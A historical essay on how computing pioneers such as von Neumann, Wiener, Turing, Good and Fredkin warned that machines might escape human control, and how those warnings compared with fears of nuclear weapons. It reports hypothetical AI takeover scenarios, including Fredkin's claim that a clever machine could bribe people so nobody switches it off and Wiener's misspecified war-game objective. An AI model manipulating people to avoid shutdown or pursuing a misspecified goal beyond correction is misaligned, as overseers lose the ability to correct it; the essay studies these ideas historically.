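# Early warnings that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and how seriously they were taken

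## Background: the atomic bomb, the computer and the start of AI research

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do things people need intelligence to do, such as reasoning, learning, using language and planning. From the 1940s on, some of the founders of computing and of AI warned that such machines might one day escape human control, and a few of them compared that danger to that of the atomic bomb. There is dispute about how seriously their colleagues took them and, in several cases, about what they said. The explicit claim that AI is, or could become, more dangerous than nuclear weapons is rare in the early record and became common only from 2014.

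The pioneers unsurprisingly thought of the bomb. The US Army had paid for both the bomb and the first American electronic computer as wartime projects, and physicists from the bomb laboratory were among the first to use the computer.

### The computer and the bomb

The US Army commissioned ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer, in 1943, as the historian Thomas Haigh notes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023). The Army wanted it for artillery tables, which told gunners how to aim, but the first real problem it was used for concerned the hydrogen bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had spent part of the war at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, arranged for ENIAC to be used on this "Super problem", as people there called it. *Teller's Technical Nemeses* (Fitzpatrick, 1998) separates the problem into two questions, whether a fusion weapon would ignite and whether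 the burning would then spread through its fuel. The ENIAC calculations, run over the winter of 1945–46, addressed only the first question and used a much simplified model.

The Los Alamos team used ENIAC before the Army's own ballistics staff did, and before anyone had declared the machine fully operational. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Nicholas Metropolis, one of the physicists involved, later attributed this to von Neumann's argument that the bomb problem would test about 95% of ENIAC's control units, and the ballistics problems only about 25%.

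A second nuclear job, in the spring of 1948, matters more to the history of computing. *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, by Haigh, Priestley and Rope, reconstructs it from the surviving flow diagrams and code. Physicists could work out the odds of what a single neutron would do next inside an exploding bomb, but they could not solve the equations for all the neutrons together. So they simulated neutrons one at a time. In von Neumann's plan of 1947, each punched card recorded the state of one neutron at one moment. ENIAC would read the card and use random numbers to determine how far the neutron flew and what happened when it hit a nucleus. The nucleus might absorb it, deflect it or split, releasing up to four new neutrons. ENIAC would then punch cards for the result, and the operators would feed those cards back in. If the number of splittings kept growing, a chain reaction was under way.

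This was the first time anyone had run a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random numbers, on an electronic computer. By the same account, it was also the first program in the modern style run on any computer. Until then, changing ENIAC's task had meant rewiring the machine and setting thousands of switches, which could take weeks or months, according to Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos. Now the instructions were stored in the machine's memory. John von Neumann's wife, Klára, seems to have done most of the diagramming and coding. She is also the source for some remarks he made about the bomb and the computer in 1945.

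The first modern computer program simulated an atomic explosion. Computers were also used to develop the hydrogen bomb. The Nuclear Museum's *Computing and the Manhattan Project* (2014) describes sixty straight days of calculation in the summer of 1951, involving ENIAC, von Neumann's new computer at Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study and a Los Alamos machine based on the Princeton design. The first full-scale hydrogen bomb test took place on 1 November 1952. Three years later von Neumann joined the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, and served until his death in 1957.

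AI's link to the bomb is easy to overstate, because military agencies supplied roughly 80% of federal research money in the 1950s and almost any expensive science of the period has a similar history. AI research drew on the same funds, but Haigh regards its founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. The shared history explains why a comparison with the bomb came readily to mind, but it is not evidence that the comparison was right.

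### The people

Nine names recur in what follows. All nine count as early pioneers, meaning people at work on computing or machine intelligence before about 1980.

In his 1945 draft design for a stored-program computer, von Neumann called the logical elements "neurons", the main parts "organs" and the store "memory", as Haigh recounts in *Conjoined Twins* (2023). At the time he was talking with a group who held that organisms and machines were fundamentally the same kind of thing. Their ideas grew into cybernetics, the study of how animals and machines steer themselves towards goals, which Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named. *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* describes both Wiener's wartime work on a prototype automatic anti-aircraft gun and his later refusal to help the military.

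Three more worked as codebreakers at Bletchley Park, the British wartime centre. Alan Turing had already set out the theory of a universal computing machine in the 1930s, and in 1950 he proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in written conversation. Haigh (2014) says the common popular claim that Turing invented the computer is wrong. Turing was at Princeton from 1936 to 1938, and von Neumann offered him a job as his assistant, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *John Louis Von Neumann*. I. J. Good, a statistician, worked under Turing's influence at Bletchley and went with him to Manchester after the war. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) records that Good also advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the film with the murderous computer HAL. Donald Michie became interested in learning machines through Turing at Bletchley, took a doctorate in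 genetics, and then founded the centre for machine intelligence at Edinburgh, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Donald Michie*. "Machine intelligence" was the usual British name for AI.

The other four all spent time at MIT. John McCarthy gave AI its name, and he and Marvin Minsky started the MIT laboratory in 1958; McCarthy soon left to found another at Stanford. Edward Fredkin was an Air Force fighter pilot whose superiors sent him to work on the computer for the SAGE air-defence network. He became a professor at MIT and, from 1971 to 1974, directed Project MAC, its large research programme on computing and AI, according to the Computer History Museum's *Edward Fredkin*. Joseph Weizenbaum, a refugee from Nazi Germany, wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation. He then turned against much of the field, and the historian Campbell-Kelly writes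 that he became AI's "sternest critic" after his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

Of the nine, only von Neumann has a record of work on nuclear weapons, so any comparison he made with the bomb would draw on inside knowledge that the others mostly lacked. The date of a statement also matters, because Good lived until 2009 and Fredkin until 2023, decades after the period ended. What a pioneer of the 1960s said in the 1990s is good evidence of what he thought in the 1990s, but not necessarily of what he thought in the 1960s.

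### The Dartmouth workshop

Histories of AI usually begin with a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1956. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) called for a two-month study by ten men. McCarthy and Minsky wrote it with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. The proposal was based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. It listed seven topics, including language, networks of artificial neurons, and creativity.

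The fifth topic was self-improvement. The proposers thought that "a truly intelligent machine" would probably improve itself, and they recommended further study. Good later relied on much the same idea when he argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", a rapid growth in machine intelligence. None of the seven topics was how to control such a machine.

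McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that the meeting's proposers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and got $7,500. Some of the people they invited never came. Most of the others came for short periods that did not all overlap, and there was "no real joint work". Only two groups had results from working programs: Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw, whose program proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel, whose program learned to play checkers. McCarthy still thought the summer was important, mainly because it named the subject. When he and Minsky asked for a laboratory at MIT two years later, they were met with enthusiasm, when they might have been met with incomprehension.

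### High hopes and AI winters

Researchers in the newly named field expected quick success. Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be driving explosive growth in science by 1978. Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many such forecasts to their original sources, puts the peak of this optimism between 1956 and 1973.

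He also found that some famous examples are unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and others the reporter had interviewed complained of invented quotations. The article also contains plain errors, such as giving Turing's first name as Ronald. Research into what the pioneers said about danger faces the same problem, because dramatic quotations spread more widely than their corrections.

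An AI winter is a period when funding and interest fall after researchers fail to deliver what they promised. The first is usually said to have lasted from about 1974 to 1980, following the British government's critical Lighthill report of 1973 and a tightening of American military funding. Haigh denies that it happened, at least for the field as a whole. He points out that membership of the main American special-interest group for AI grew from 1,241 when the report appeared to 3,500 by mid-1978. That is good evidence against a general collapse of interest but weaker evidence about funding, and Haigh allows that a few prominent laboratories may well have suffered. The histories Muehlhauser read do agree that by the mid-1970s most researchers had come to see human-level AI as far harder than they once thought.

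A second boom came in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from human specialists to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. The boom collapsed at the end of the decade, and a slump of about twenty years followed. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* traces the phrase "AI winter" to a 1984 conference panel at which Drew McDermott of Yale imagined every sponsor withdrawing funding at once. People were calling this scenario the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

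The current boom began around 2012, when faster hardware made large neural networks practical. These swings affected how warnings sounded. A researcher could have thought in 1965 that a dangerous machine was perhaps twenty years away and in 1990 that it would never come, without changing his mind about whether it would be dangerous.

### What the terms mean

Warnings about AI differ in how bad an outcome they describe, and three terms help distinguish them. A takeover means machines gain lasting control of human affairs, against human wishes or without anyone's consent. The first poll of researchers, in 1972, used this word. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of a major war or worse. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) sets a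 similar threshold, at harms that matter morally at least as much as extinction.

Catastrophe, machine takeover and existential disaster do not always occur together. A war fought with badly designed automatic weapons could be catastrophic, killing millions, without any machine taking control. A takeover might kill nobody and still be existential if people could never reverse it. Most people who fear nuclear war think of it as catastrophic without being sure that it would end the species. Somebody who calls AI "worse than the bomb" may therefore mean any of these kinds of harm, or only that the harm is more likely or harder to stop.

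Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons come in two kinds. A ranking comparison is the claim that AI is, or could become, more dangerous than the bomb. An invented example is "The thinking machine will prove a greater peril to mankind than the hydrogen bomb." A likeness comparison is only the claim that the two are alike in some respect, such as the scale of the harm, the duties of scientists or the need for control. An invented example is "Like the physicists of 1945, the builders of thinking machines must answer for what they make." Someone can accept a likeness comparison without believing that AI is more dangerous than the bomb.

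Wiener (1947), in *A Scientist Rebels*, called guided missiles "the still imperfect supplement to the atom bomb and to bacterial warfare". Because Wiener founded cybernetics, the phrase could be mistaken for an early warning about AI.

"Taken seriously" is just as vague. It could mean that people believed a warning, or at least thought it had a fair chance of being true. It could also mean that they worked through the argument in print, or that someone paid for work on the problem. In the most demanding sense, it means that people stopped, slowed or changed something they would otherwise have done.

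Each of these calls for different evidence, such as polls for belief, publications for study and budgets for money. A change of course is the hardest to establish, because it requires some idea of what would have happened without the warning. People can also take a warning seriously in one sense but not another. A researcher may believe that AI could end in disaster and keep building it, perhaps because a rival would build it anyway. A foundation may fund safety research on a danger that it thinks improbable, because the stakes are high.

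Wiener changed course in a letter to a research scientist at an aircraft company, who had asked him for a copy of a wartime paper that would help with missile work. Wiener refused, and said he did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". He conceded that the scientist could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort.

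## What the pioneers said about machines and the bomb

Before 1980, three of the nine pioneers compared the dangers of computers or thinking machines with those of nuclear weapons: von Neumann in 1945, Wiener in 1947 and 1948, and Fredkin in the 1970s. There is no reliable record that any of them called the machines more dangerous. Von Neumann may have said so to his wife, but most of what survives of that conversation is about the bomb.

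### Von Neumann's night in 1945

Klára von Neumann recalled that one night in early 1945 her husband John, just back from Los Alamos, woke in alarm and began to talk. In her account, quoted in George Dyson's history *Turing's Cathedral* (2012), he called what they were creating "a monster" that would change history, "provided there is any history left". He said that this was "only the beginning", but he thought it impossible not to see the work through, both for military reasons and because it would be unethical for scientists not to do what they knew to be feasible, however terrible the consequences.

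Von Neumann went on to say that the new "energy source" would lead every country to regard its scientists as its "most hated" and "most wanted" citizens, according to The Economist's *John von Neumann, not the coldest of cold warriors* (2021). He said that the world could be conquered, but that "this nation of puritans" would not take its chance, and that people would travel far beyond the moon if they could keep pace with what they created. Then he turned to automation, which he expected to become indispensable, and grew so agitated that he needed a strong drink and sleeping pills to get back to sleep.

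Most of this is plainly about the bomb. In early 1945 ENIAC was still unfinished. Von Neumann and his colleagues were creating the atomic bomb "now", for military reasons, and it was the bomb that might leave no history behind it. The "energy source" cannot be a computer either. The one ambiguous line is "only the beginning", which could mean that bigger bombs, computers or both would follow.

The claim that von Neumann feared machines more than the bomb comes from later writers. Dyson remarked that nuclear weapons worried von Neumann less that night than "the growing powers of machines" did. The Economist goes further, reporting that he told Klára the computer would one day be even more important than the bomb, and "potentially even more dangerous". Neither presents the comparison as a direct quotation from von Neumann. At least one other author has since reported Klára as saying that the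 computers scared her husband most.

If the paraphrases are accurate, this is the earliest ranking comparison by decades. There is some reason to trust them. Von Neumann had joined the ENIAC project after a chance meeting in the summer of 1944, so he was certainly thinking about computing, and Dyson may well have read more of Klára's account than he printed. But both paraphrases seem to come from the same account, in which case they count as only one source.

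Klára was still writing her memoirs at least twelve years after that night. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Klára Dán*, they were unpublished and still unfinished when she died in 1963. Their last page describes her life in La Jolla, California, where she moved after von Neumann's death in 1957. By then she had lived through Hiroshima, the hydrogen bomb and her own career programming ENIAC, any of which could have affected her memory of what von Neumann said about computers.

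Accounts differ even on where the conversation took place. The Economist sets it in Los Alamos, while other versions have von Neumann newly home from there. Home is more likely, because according to Engelsberg Ideas his work was secret until the war ended, and Klára seems to have first seen Los Alamos after December 1945, when he cabled her to bring her riding and skating things. The secrecy may also have kept him from saying clearly what the monster was.

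Reviewers differed on how far to trust Dyson's book overall. Sullivan (2012) called it "engaging and authoritative" in *Turing's Cathedral*, a review for *Physics Today*. *Von Neumann's computer* (2012), a review in Physics World, called it "fascinating but flawed".

Von Neumann's own published writing is a better check. *Can We Survive Technology?*, a magazine essay he wrote in 1955, the year he joined the Atomic Energy Commission, argued that even smaller technological changes than those then expected "profoundly transform political and social relationships". An extract from Ananyo Bhattacharya's biography, published in Literary Hub as *The Real Life and Times of the Scientist Who Inspired Dr Strangelove*, summarises the rest. The one technology he compared with nuclear war was control of the climate. He predicted that interventions in the climate would bind nations' affairs together "more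 thoroughly than the threat of a nuclear or any other war" had done, and he warned of new forms of "climatic warfare". He also predicted that solid-state electronics would make computers much faster and so speed up automation. He thought that "for progress there is no cure" and that all technical progress would find military uses.

According to Bhattacharya, von Neumann proved in a 1948 lecture that information-processing machines could, under certain circumstances, reproduce, grow and evolve. This could have been the basis for a warning about machines, but when he spoke of humanity destroying itself he seems to have had weapons in mind. Shortly after Hiroshima he suggested, half seriously, that exploding stars were civilisations that had committed "cosmic suicide".

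Von Neumann also told the mathematician Stanisław Ulam that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching a "singularity" in history, "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". In the words Ulam recorded, he was talking about technology in general, though people often quote this as an early remark about superintelligence. Bhattacharya notes that people still debate whether von Neumann meant something good or bad.

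If von Neumann concluded in 1945 that computers were more dangerous than the bomb, he did not say so in *Fortune* ten years later, where he wrote about the weather instead. He may have told his wife something he was unwilling to publish, but the omission is a reason to doubt that he held this view.

### Wiener, Hiroshima and the automatic factory

Wiener's comparisons are much better documented because he published them himself. When he refused to share his missile paper in January 1947, he wrote that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had learned that such work ends with "unlimited powers in the hands of the people" a scientist trusts least. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had also shown him that giving out scientific information was not always innocent. He was likening the duties of scientists in the two cases, and the weapon he had in mind was a guided missile.

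That month he also cancelled a talk at a symposium on high-speed calculating machines because the military was paying for it, and the cancellation made national news, according to Strand's *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*.

Even sympathisers doubted that refusing would achieve much. In *Pure Science*, published that April in the Trotskyist paper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal "an honorable act", especially when most scientists seemed content with their new public esteem and higher salaries. But he thought it "of limited utility", and said that Wiener knew this. He also conceded that some of Wiener's critics had the more logical argument, though he thought their moral standards were lower.

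*The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948), described the fast computer as the "central nervous system" of an automatic factory. Photoelectric cells and thermometers would be its sense organs, and motors would do the work. Wiener wrote that "long before Nagasaki" he had seen in this "another social potentiality of unheard-of importance for good and for evil". The word "another" puts the computer in the same class as the bomb but doesn't rank them.

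Wiener went on to describe an economic harm. The steam shovel had made the human arm nearly worthless in the labour market, and the new machines would do the same to the brain, at least for routine decisions. In the end a person of average ability or less would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". Wiener took this warning to one or two senior figures in the CIO, the American union federation, who listened sympathetically, but neither he nor they could take it further. He also mentioned the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, who had imagined machines dominating mankind, and said that this was now an immediate and literal problem, but he turned at once to what machines would do to wages.

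Wiener mentioned the bomb again a few paragraphs later, writing that he and his colleagues could only hand their new science over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". He used Hiroshima here as evidence about the people who would own the machines, and did not discuss whether a computer could do more harm than a bomb.

Wiener also thought it useless to suppress the work, since that would leave it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". This was consistent with his recent decision to withhold a paper on principle, because he did not expect his refusal to stop missiles or computers. He wanted to avoid contributing to them himself, and he advised colleagues to inform the public and to work in fields far from war, such as physiology. Some people hoped that the benefits of understanding man and society better would outweigh the new science's contribution to the concentration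 of power. Wiener called that "a very slight hope".

Some later writers have made Wiener sound closer to ranking machines as more dangerous than the bomb. According to The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener*, he feared that computers and automatic machinery could lead to "even greater disasters" than the nuclear attacks if they stayed in the hands of secret military and industrial organisations. The comparison is conditional and in another writer's words, but the condition fits what Wiener wrote. He held that the danger came "not from the machine itself but from what man makes of it", a line quoted in the introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*.

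Wiener's starkest sentence on the subject went unpublished. In 1949 *The New York Times* asked him for an article on the coming machine age. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, the editor turned down two drafts and asked Wiener to combine them, but he declined. The second draft, which survives at MIT, includes an early version of his argument that machines will do what people ask and not what they ought to ask. It ends with his warning that we can be humble and live well with the machines' help, "or we can be arrogant and die". He did not compare this danger with that of the bomb.

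Wiener also wrote about machines that would conduct a war themselves. Freethink quotes him as fearing that autonomous weapons might adopt a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed national survival. Whether machines or nuclear weapons are worse hardly matters to this kind of argument, since the machine does its damage through the weapons it directs.

### Fredkin's interview

Fredkin's warning is the fullest of the three and the closest to the modern argument about AI. Pamela McCorduck printed it in *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of the field based on interviews with its founders.

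Fredkin said that for five dollars he could buy a better machine than one that had cost five million twenty years before. He expected that one day a paper boy would be able to save enough in a month to buy the hardware he needed. At that point "some mad genius", perhaps a kid working alone, could build on everyone else's results and develop AI in private. The bomb had needed an enormous wartime project, but Fredkin thought AI's dependence on big government-funded laboratories was "only a temporary phase". He said that nobody could license computers, and that the only measure that might work was to make using electricity a capital offence, suddenly and all over the world.

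He also did not think that responsible people could prevent the work by declining to do it, because somebody else would. He said the Soviet Union was "working on it like crazy". He did not attribute this to wickedness, because the Russians could see as well as he could that the first person to build a world-changing machine might be a mad scientist in the mountains of Ecuador. Only another AI could find such a person, he argued, so society would need AI to protect itself.

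Fredkin thought that switching the machine off would not help either. Whatever its real motives, a machine that clever could make sure nobody wanted to switch it off, for instance by offering "a few tidbits, like the cure for this and that". People would also have little time to react, because such machines might make in hours the progress that had taken human societies tens of thousands of years. He worried more that the Stanford AI laboratory might take over the world than that the United States might.

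Fredkin treated nuclear war as a separate danger. He said it was "equally frightening" that the world had developed so many ways of destroying itself, such as thermonuclear war and "a new kind of biological hazard". He thought it possible but not probable that humanity would survive all this, unless many people consciously tried to avoid the disaster. "Equally" presumably refers to the dangers of AI he had been describing. If so, he judged AI and nuclear war about equally frightening, and this is the closest any of the nine came before 1980 to comparing the two in words that are reliably his own.

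The interview is a much better source than Klára's memoir, because Fredkin was speaking for himself to an interviewer who published his words while he was alive and could object to them. In *Pamela McCorduck*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, McCorduck said that the National Science Foundation and two military funders had all declined to support her research for the book. The money came from an anonymous private donor, who she later learned was Fredkin. By her account, he was a wealthy man who liked "crackpot ideas" and thought her history was one. His funding gives no reason to doubt that he said what she printed, though it might make a reader wonder about the space he gets in the book.

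His account of his colleagues needs more care, because it is only his side. "I can't persuade anyone else in the field to worry this way," he told McCorduck. He said that his colleagues, none of whom he named, got annoyed when he raised the subject. Some admitted that he was right but said it would be "a great disservice to the world to mention all this". Others told him to wait until it was more obvious that there would be artificial intelligences, but he thought that would be too late.

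If Fredkin reported them fairly, some of these people accepted his conclusion and objected only to his saying it aloud. At least one colleague, Minsky, was willing to discuss the question in public. The same chapter quotes him as wanting "a certain number of people worrying" about whether AI would be a huge disaster or one of the best events in the universe.

### Other candidates

In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile, as nuclear reactors were then called, to ask whether machines could be creative. An idea entering an ordinary mind is like a neutron entering a pile that is too small, where it causes a brief disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows "until the whole pile is destroyed". Turing asked whether a machine could be made "super-critical" in the same way, so that one idea would set off a whole theory. The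 comparison is easy to mistake for a warning about dangerous machines. Turing did say in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control, but he did not use the atomic pile in that argument.

U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* printed an interview with Wiener, who died in 1964, and asked him about the danger of thinking machines "taking over from man himself". So the idea of a machine takeover was familiar enough for a mass-market news magazine to ask an expert about it. The same feature quoted a Dr Fano, who compared computers to knives rather than to the bomb. He agreed that a computer could be dangerous in irresponsible hands, "just like a knife", and added that nobody would think of banning knives.

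The claim Elon Musk made in 2014, that AI may be worse than nuclear weapons, therefore has no well-documented precedent among the early pioneers before 1980. Their recorded statements include several that liken the two and one that seems to rate the dangers as equal. Later writers also attribute to von Neumann a ranking of one above the other, and a full text of Klára von Neumann's memoir might settle whether it is his.

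## The case that machines could escape control

The pioneers published or broadcast most of their reasons for thinking machines could escape control, so these are much better documented than any comparison they made with nuclear weapons. Turing argued in 1951 that machines able to learn would overtake people. Wiener argued in 1960 that a machine could cause a disaster without being cleverer than people, if it pursued the wrong purpose faster than they could intervene. From 1959, Good also argued that clever machines would design still cleverer ones. An objection to one of these arguments may not apply to the others.

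### Machines that learn

Turing (1951) set out his version of this case in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester where a panel discussed each guest's talk. The regular panellists included Max Newman and Peter Hilton, mathematicians who had worked with him at Bletchley Park.

Turing supposed that engineers could build a machine that learned from experience, and that people could educate it much like a child. Once machines had started to think in this way, he said, they would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". They would never die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines "to take control" at some stage, as Samuel Butler had imagined in his novel *Erewhon*.

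Turing gave reasons to think that machines would surpass people in ability, but almost none to think that they would then take control. A machine could be better than people at every kind of thinking and still follow their instructions. His argument needed a further premise, either about the machine's goals or about how much control people would hand over to it.

He did not give one in his other BBC talk on the subject either. There, as *Mocking AI Panic* recounts, he imagined a machine thinking more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He added that people would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments. He did not think the danger was close, but he said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

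In the mid-1940s, by the same account, newspapers had already warned in more lurid terms that the "controlled monster", a room-sized computer, could become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". Turing's listeners may well have heard the idea of a takeover before, but probably not from someone who had designed computers and could describe how it might happen.

### A machine too fast to correct

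Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* with a belief he thought most people held, that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers have not put in. People inferred that humans could always interfere with a machine, and so they "pooh-poohed" the danger. Wiener rejected both the belief and the inference. He had given the article as a lecture to American scientists in December 1959, and *Science* published it in May 1960.

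Wiener's main evidence was an IBM program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing machines scored each possible move, using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and made the highest-scoring move. An opponent could learn such a machine's habits and exploit them. A learning machine also paused periodically to review its past games and changed the weights to those that best matched the games it had won. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, the IBM program could beat the person who had programmed it. He concluded that such machines had already escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers.

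A checkers program is harmless, but Wiener argued that speed could make machines dangerous. He accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they built. But if it worked much faster than they did, they might not understand what it had done until long after it had finished. He compared this to driving, where a car may hit a wall before the driver can see it and brake.

This also bears on the idea that people can always switch a machine off. Wiener described patients with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles work but the brain no longer receives signals about the position of the limbs. Such a patient is strong enough to stand but still falls over. In the same way, people could have a working off switch and not find out until too late that they should have used it.

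Suppose a government wants a learning machine to decide when to fire its missiles. The machine has to learn from experience, but nobody can give it experience of nuclear war, because enough wars to learn from would probably leave "humanity already wiped out". Weapons would also have changed in the meantime. The programmers therefore have to train it on war games, as armies train officers, and a war game needs rules for deciding who has won.

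Wiener did not specify any rules, but in one possible version a side gains points by destroying enemy bases and loses points when its own are destroyed. The programmers leave cities out of the scoring because they forget them or think them too obvious to mention. Over thousands of games, the machine learns to expose cities in order to protect bases, without any malfunction or intent to harm. In a real war it follows the same policy, too quickly for anyone to object, and the country is destroyed even though it wins on points.

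Wiener retold "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs, for the same reason. A man is given a charm that grants wishes, and he wishes for £200. Soon afterwards an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The man has got what he asked for, but he would have stopped the charm if he could have seen how it would produce the money.

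Wiener's other example, a bottle factory, is less convincing. Its owner sets it to maximise production and is bankrupted by bottles that nobody will buy, because he failed to stop it six months earlier. Most owners would notice the unsold bottles in that time. A badly chosen purpose becomes a disaster, rather than a nuisance that people can see and correct, only when the machine acts too fast to be interrupted or does something that cannot be undone.

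Wiener included this condition in the article's best-known sentence. He wrote that if we use a machine that we cannot interfere with once it has started, "because the action is so fast and irrevocable", we need to make certain that its purpose is one "which we really desire" and not just "a colorful imitation of it". *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) treats this as an early statement of what researchers now call the alignment problem, or how to ensure that AI systems act in keeping with human values. It quotes the sentence without the clause about speed, which makes the warning look more general than it was.

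Elsewhere in the article, Wiener argued more generally that slavery was self-contradictory as well as cruel, because owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought a clever Greek slave must often have run the affairs of a duller Roman master. He wrote that as machines operated at a higher level, the domination Butler had foreseen would come "nearer and nearer".

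The analogy to Greek slaves is weaker than the war game, because the slaves had interests of their own before they were enslaved, and Wiener did not explain where a machine would get any. He also thought the brain would remain better than machines at some level of thinking for a long time. But he thought it naive to assume that the faster people rushed to use their new powers, the better things would be.

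### Does a machine need a will?

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned in the way Wiener described, published a refutation in *Science* four months later, on 16 September 1960. In the extracts printed in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it "does not possess a will", and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's. They are either specified directly or are "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the specified ones by the programmer's rules. According to Samuel, anyone who thought otherwise either believed in magic or believed that the human will was an illusion and that people were as mechanical as machines.

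Freethink reproduces a newspaper's coverage of the dispute from the time, under a headline about IBM experts and electronic brains that posed no threat of taking over the world.

Samuel's reassurance does not answer Wiener, because it fairly describes how the missile accident would happen. If Samuel was right on every point, the machine would have no will, but the country would still be destroyed. The programmers would have given the machine its aim of scoring points, and the machine would have used their rules to derive its policy of exposing cities from that aim, as a subsidiary intention.

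"Nothing comes out which has not been put in" can mean that everything the machine does follows from its program and its data, which is true. It can also mean that the programmers knew what would follow, which was false even of Samuel's own program, which played better checkers than he did. Only the second claim, if true, would make a machine safe. A similar saying was that a computer does only what people program it to do, except when it goes wrong. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, called this a cliché that had been useful for explaining early computers to beginners but had "begun to wear thin".

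Samuel's reply is stronger against the passage on slavery. If a machine has only the interests its makers gave it, making it more intelligent gives it no reason to resent them. The reply also weakens Turing's argument that more intelligent machines would take control, because Turing didn't explain why they would want it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) later described AI as "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

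Wiener had once agreed with Samuel about the will, writing in an earlier paper that the dangers of the machine were not "those of an independent will" but came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel (1981) quoted this with approval nearly thirty years later, in draft comments on the paper for P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh. The two men thus disagreed less about what machines are than about how much harm human stupidity could do with a fast machine. When U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely such a danger and called it "essentially intellectual laziness".

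In 1981, Samuel still dismissed Wiener's warnings. He wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", that these fears had proved "largely unjustified", and that people who shared them were blaming the computer for man's failings. He had some evidence, since computers had improved rapidly over twenty years and done a great deal of good without causing anything like the disaster Wiener feared.

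However, that record is a poor test of Wiener's central warning, which was about machines that learn, act too fast for people to intervene, and do things that nobody can undo. Hardly any computer in 1981 met all three conditions. Samuel also conceded that Wiener had been calm in the early 1950s partly because computers were so crude compared with the brain, and that the gap had narrowed a great deal since. In another version of his comments, he said the latest chips would have made Wiener much more worried.

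### The intelligence explosion

Wiener's argument works even for a machine of modest ability. Good assumes that machines will become much more able than people, and tries to show how quickly this could happen.

Von Neumann had already come close to the idea. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, he said that machines that build other machines have a "critical size". Below it they can only produce machines simpler than themselves, but above it the process can become "explosive", with each machine producing others that are more complex and more capable than it is. The language, like Turing's atomic pile, comes from nuclear physics. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early thinking about AI as a possible catastrophe, quotes the lectures at length, and in those passages von Neumann did not call the process dangerous.

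*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) was based on a lecture Good had given at IBM the previous December, and most of it concerned the brain and the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. The warning takes up a few lines near the end. Good wrote that once someone had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could set it to work designing a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Whether the result was "a Utopia or ... the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

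This is close to what Wiener asked for a year later, with far more at stake. Good did not say how anyone could give a machine such an aim or check that the machine had it.

He suspected that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was near a critical size of its own, so the world would pass very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many. He therefore thought it especially important to work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and "give human beings a chance to adapt". He guessed that a really useful artificial brain was twenty years away, with a range of about 13 to 30 years, and thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within a century.

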